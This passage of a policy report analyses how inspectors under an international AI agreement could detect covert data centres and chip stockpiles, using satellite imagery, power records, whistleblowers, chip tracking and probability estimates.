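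Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle show on its own whether a state is complying. Three rely on security features in chips or on devices attached to them. The other three involve people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement. The layers that involve people need little new technology, so states could use them soonest, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as "unclear". This uncertainty is a particular problem for finding hidden sites, because nobody can attach a monitoring device to a chip they don't know about.

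Inspectors may also have strong powers that nobody uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another. The other state can't refuse. No state has made such a demand since the treaty took effect in 1997. A similar right for data centres would help only if some government were suspicious and bold enough to use it.

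The think tank IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. Such monitoring could raise the suspicion required for an inspection.

### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that searchers could find most openly built facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW). Detection quickly becomes much harder below that size.

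The main reason is cooling. A 10 MW facility fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers of a kind that usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. Smaller facilities can use the same equipment as their neighbours:

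| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, except the middle one, which Koopmanschap and Barten inferred from the other two. The top row gives a 70% confidence interval, which is probably too low because Pilz and Heim had poor information on Chinese sites and on data centres that companies run for themselves.

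An inspectorate that made 3,000 visits a year, about as many as nuclear inspectors make, could visit 1,325 sites in less than six months but would need ten years to visit 30,000. Even then, it would have visited only buildings already known to be data centres. Millions of American commercial buildings use about as much electricity as a 0.1 MW data centre.

The 10 MW limit rests largely on one analysis. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. It recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

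Four misses are too few to establish a precise limit. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to work anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger facilities it was tested on, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. If there were 20 larger facilities, a classifier with a true detection rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of recognising all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

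A site below the limit could still reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take about a month, and 1,000 would take less than ten months. Some proposals set their limits far below what satellites can check. A draft agreement that Scher and others published in 2025 would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is about 1/600 of the computing power of the facilities that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable.

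All of these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They give no detection probability for this range and say they have not studied concealment in enough depth. Clymer's results don't help here, because his classifier was not trained on owners who adapt to it.

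### Combining several searches

No single source has to be very good if inspectors have several of them and enough time. Suppose that satellite images have a 30% chance of revealing a certain hidden data centre in any given year, electricity records 20% and supplier records 20%. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

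- 1 − 0.448 = 55% within one year;
- 1 − 0.448² = 80% within two years.

The calculation is much less reassuring if the sources have the same blind spots. Suppose that 40% of possible hidden projects are invisible to all three, for example because they are too small. The average detection rates are still 30%, 20% and 20%, so the rates for the remaining 60% of projects must be higher, at 50%, 33% and 33%. This changes the combined result:

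| Time spent searching | Chance of detection if the sources are independent | Chance if 40% of projects are invisible to all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% |
| 2 years | 80% | 57% |
| 5 years | 98% | 60% |

In the second case, searching for longer hardly helps after the first few years. Inspectors who tested each source separately would measure the same three rates in both cases, so they couldn't tell which column applied. They would have to test all three sources on the same sites and see whether the sources missed the same ones.

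Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. This is a good reason to combine them. But both signals weaken as a site gets smaller, so a site too small to notice in satellite images is also less likely to stand out in the power records. The two sources can therefore be strongly correlated across sites of all sizes, even if they are nearly independent among sites of the same size.

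Better coverage also produces more false alarms. Suppose that inspectors search images of 100,000 buildings, five of which are hidden data centres. Their software recognises 90% of data centres and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. On average it will flag 4.5 data centres and about 1,000 other buildings, so only about one flag in 220 is correct. If they searched a million buildings for the same five sites, only about one flag in 2,200 would be correct.

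They could reduce the false alarms by checking the flagged buildings against electricity records. If that check confirms 80% of the real sites and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, about 3.6 real sites and 50 false alarms remain. Inspectors could plausibly visit all of them. But requiring evidence from both sources lowers the detection rate from 90% to 72%, whereas acting on evidence from either one would raise it. An agreement would need a rule for how much evidence justifies a visit, and governments that dislike inspections will probably want a strict one.

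### People who know

A large project needs engineers, technicians, guards and suppliers, any of whom might report it. If 200 people know what a site is for, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. The chance falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but each is ten times less likely to report it.

This is why Baker and colleagues say that a whistleblower programme depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. A government can involve fewer people and choose loyal ones. The formula also treats each person's decision as independent, which is doubtful when they all face the same punishment.

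Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on some AI research, eight of which concern covert projects. He informally ranks whistleblowers first among those eight, based on costs and benefits. He suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The commission funds these rewards from fines on companies. A treaty organisation might collect nothing from a state that runs a secret laboratory, so it would need another source of money.

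Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, though the figure could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one includes. Tens of thousands is few enough for intelligence services to notice some unusual movements. Inspectors could also interview people, but interviews are harder to rely on because a trained person may lie successfully. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening staff. Scher thinks even a weak test could help decide whom to investigate further.

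These methods will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a project. Software is also much easier to copy and harder to notice than a team of scientists. But Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### The AI 2040 estimate

The scenario *AI 2040* includes a numerical estimate of how much computing power a country could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other verify compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote it, presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The deal could fail if one side secretly kept enough chips to continue development alone.

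The scenario's supplement on covert projects, as a reader quotes it in the comments on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, considers an attempt by China to divert chips. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The United States carries out the plan's policies competently.
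- China's diversion is also competent, and begins a year before the deal.
- The share is measured at the start of the deal.
- Only unambiguous evidence counts, so the United States might already have strong suspicions.

The range is an 80% interval, so there is a one-in-five chance that the true share is outside it. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million that exist worldwide at the start of 2029 in the scenario. This estimate doesn't account for the chance that someone finds the project later. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

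Two summaries of the plan give similar percentages for slightly different things. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia would lead to the rest. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox says that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare. But a country could leave a large data centre undeclared, so the 99% is not a detection rate.

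These figures are more optimistic than what outsiders can achieve today. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million or so H100-equivalents to stay unaccounted for, which is 5% of the current world total. Part of the difference is reasonable because they used public data, while the scenario's governments can demand sales records and send auditors. The smuggled share could also shrink as production grows. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate were about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025 but would be 0.33% of 200 million. The scenario's range is therefore plausible if smuggling grows much more slowly than production, but too low if the two grow together.

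The AI Futures Project treats the estimate as provisional. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and it lists the topic among those where more research could considerably improve the analysis.

### Finding a project and limiting its size

The AI 2040 figure is an estimate of how large a hidden project could be, and is little help in judging whether anyone would find it. Inspectors can work out the maximum size without finding the project. If they can account for 99% of 200 million H100-equivalents, no hidden project can have more than the remaining 2 million.

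Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on chips partly for this reason. They expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and several small sites can work together as one large one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, one company makes the lithography machines used to produce the chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would only have to search for the ones made earlier.

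A limit on size is useful because a project with fewer chips makes slower progress. AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow the "intelligence explosion" (a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI) by a factor of six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

In the scenario, about 100 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research. A covert project with 1.5 million would have about 67 times less compute. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, which is a long extrapolation, the covert project would take about 26 years to make the progress that an unrestricted project with 100 million makes in one year, with an 80% interval of 10 to 44 years. The scenario delays superintelligence by ten years, so the slowdown is more than enough at the central estimate but barely enough at the low end.

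The covert project could also go faster by using other people's discoveries. AI Futures Project argues that algorithms spread to covert projects but chips don't, so its plan lets legal projects grow by adding chips and restricts new algorithms. According to the same post, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that this would create "dry tinder", a huge stock of computers that governments could redirect to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. A smaller world stock would reduce that danger and leave fewer chips to track.

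### Data centres under the sea

A state might also put a data centre somewhere inspectors rarely look, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines this possibility for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has built an underwater data centre close to that size. The best-documented example, a capsule that Microsoft operated off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, held 864 servers and used 240 kW. The cluster would need 150–200 MW, at least 600 times as much, and would occupy 75 to 100 larger capsules.

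Teague and colleagues conclude that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians fix many common faults by hand, for instance by unplugging and cleaning a connector. They can't do this inside a sealed capsule until a ship has brought it up. A rich state could install a lot of spare equipment, but the training would cost more and take longer.

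Inspectors would have different chances of noticing such a cluster at different stages:

| Method | While it is being built or repaired | While it is running |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-sensing satellites | Little use | Unlikely to work except in shallow, calm water |
| Underwater microphones | Not assessed | Might detect it from roughly 5–20 km, but could confuse it with other equipment |
| Optical and radar satellites | The best chance, from ships and shipyards | Can't detect the capsules directly |

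Construction is easier to notice because it needs unusual equipment. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. Commercial ships normally broadcast their positions.

Satellites would provide no such warning if the state had finished the work before monitoring began, though archived images and shipping records from that period could help. Frequent repairs would also bring ships back to the site.

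Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites much less likely than ordinary-looking buildings on land, where repairs are easy and deliveries attract little attention. This seems right, and it suggests inspectors should spend most of their effort on land.

### Large projects and small experiments

Researchers disagree about whether secrecy will get harder or easier as AI develops. Some expect frontier AI to need so many chips and people that a secret project would eventually leak or fall behind. Others expect better algorithms and dispersed training to let smaller, less visible projects do the same work.

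In his paper, Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than 8 H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size, so a ban on research can't rely on finding the computers.

But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so developers have to run bigger tests. Scher also cites research showing that several of the most important innovations have different benefits at small and large scale. So a group with eight chips might invent something valuable without being able to tell. The group would become easier to detect once it tried to build a frontier model.

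The same disagreement came up in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario. One reader argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on giant data centres would not be enough. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Even if that figure is right on average, it doesn't rule out the single exceptional discovery that worried the first reader.

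Keeping research secret from the public would not solve the problem either. Another reply described a rule that would let American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories but keep discoveries from the public. If a laboratory then found a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know it, and each could use it without the other noticing. The first reader conceded that this would still be very dangerous but thought the delay would be worthwhile.

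Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Each would be below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable detection. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres, and therefore many more of them.

A dispersed project also has more sites that inspectors could find. Suppose that each 5,000-chip site has a 1% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others. A project with 100,000 chips would have 20 sites and an 18% chance that inspectors found at least one. A project with 1.5 million chips, the AI 2040 median, would have 300 sites and a 95% chance. Dispersal therefore weakens detection much more for a modest project than for a very large one. The advantage to inspectors shrinks if their methods miss all the sites for the same reason, but grows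 if one discovery leads them to the others through a common supplier.

The size of project that inspectors need to find will probably fall. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is the lowest estimate mentioned earlier, work that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. Satellite images would probably reveal a site with 100,000 if its owner built it openly, but not one with 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Monitoring known chips would also get more expensive as inspectors had to cover smaller projects, but they would know where to look.
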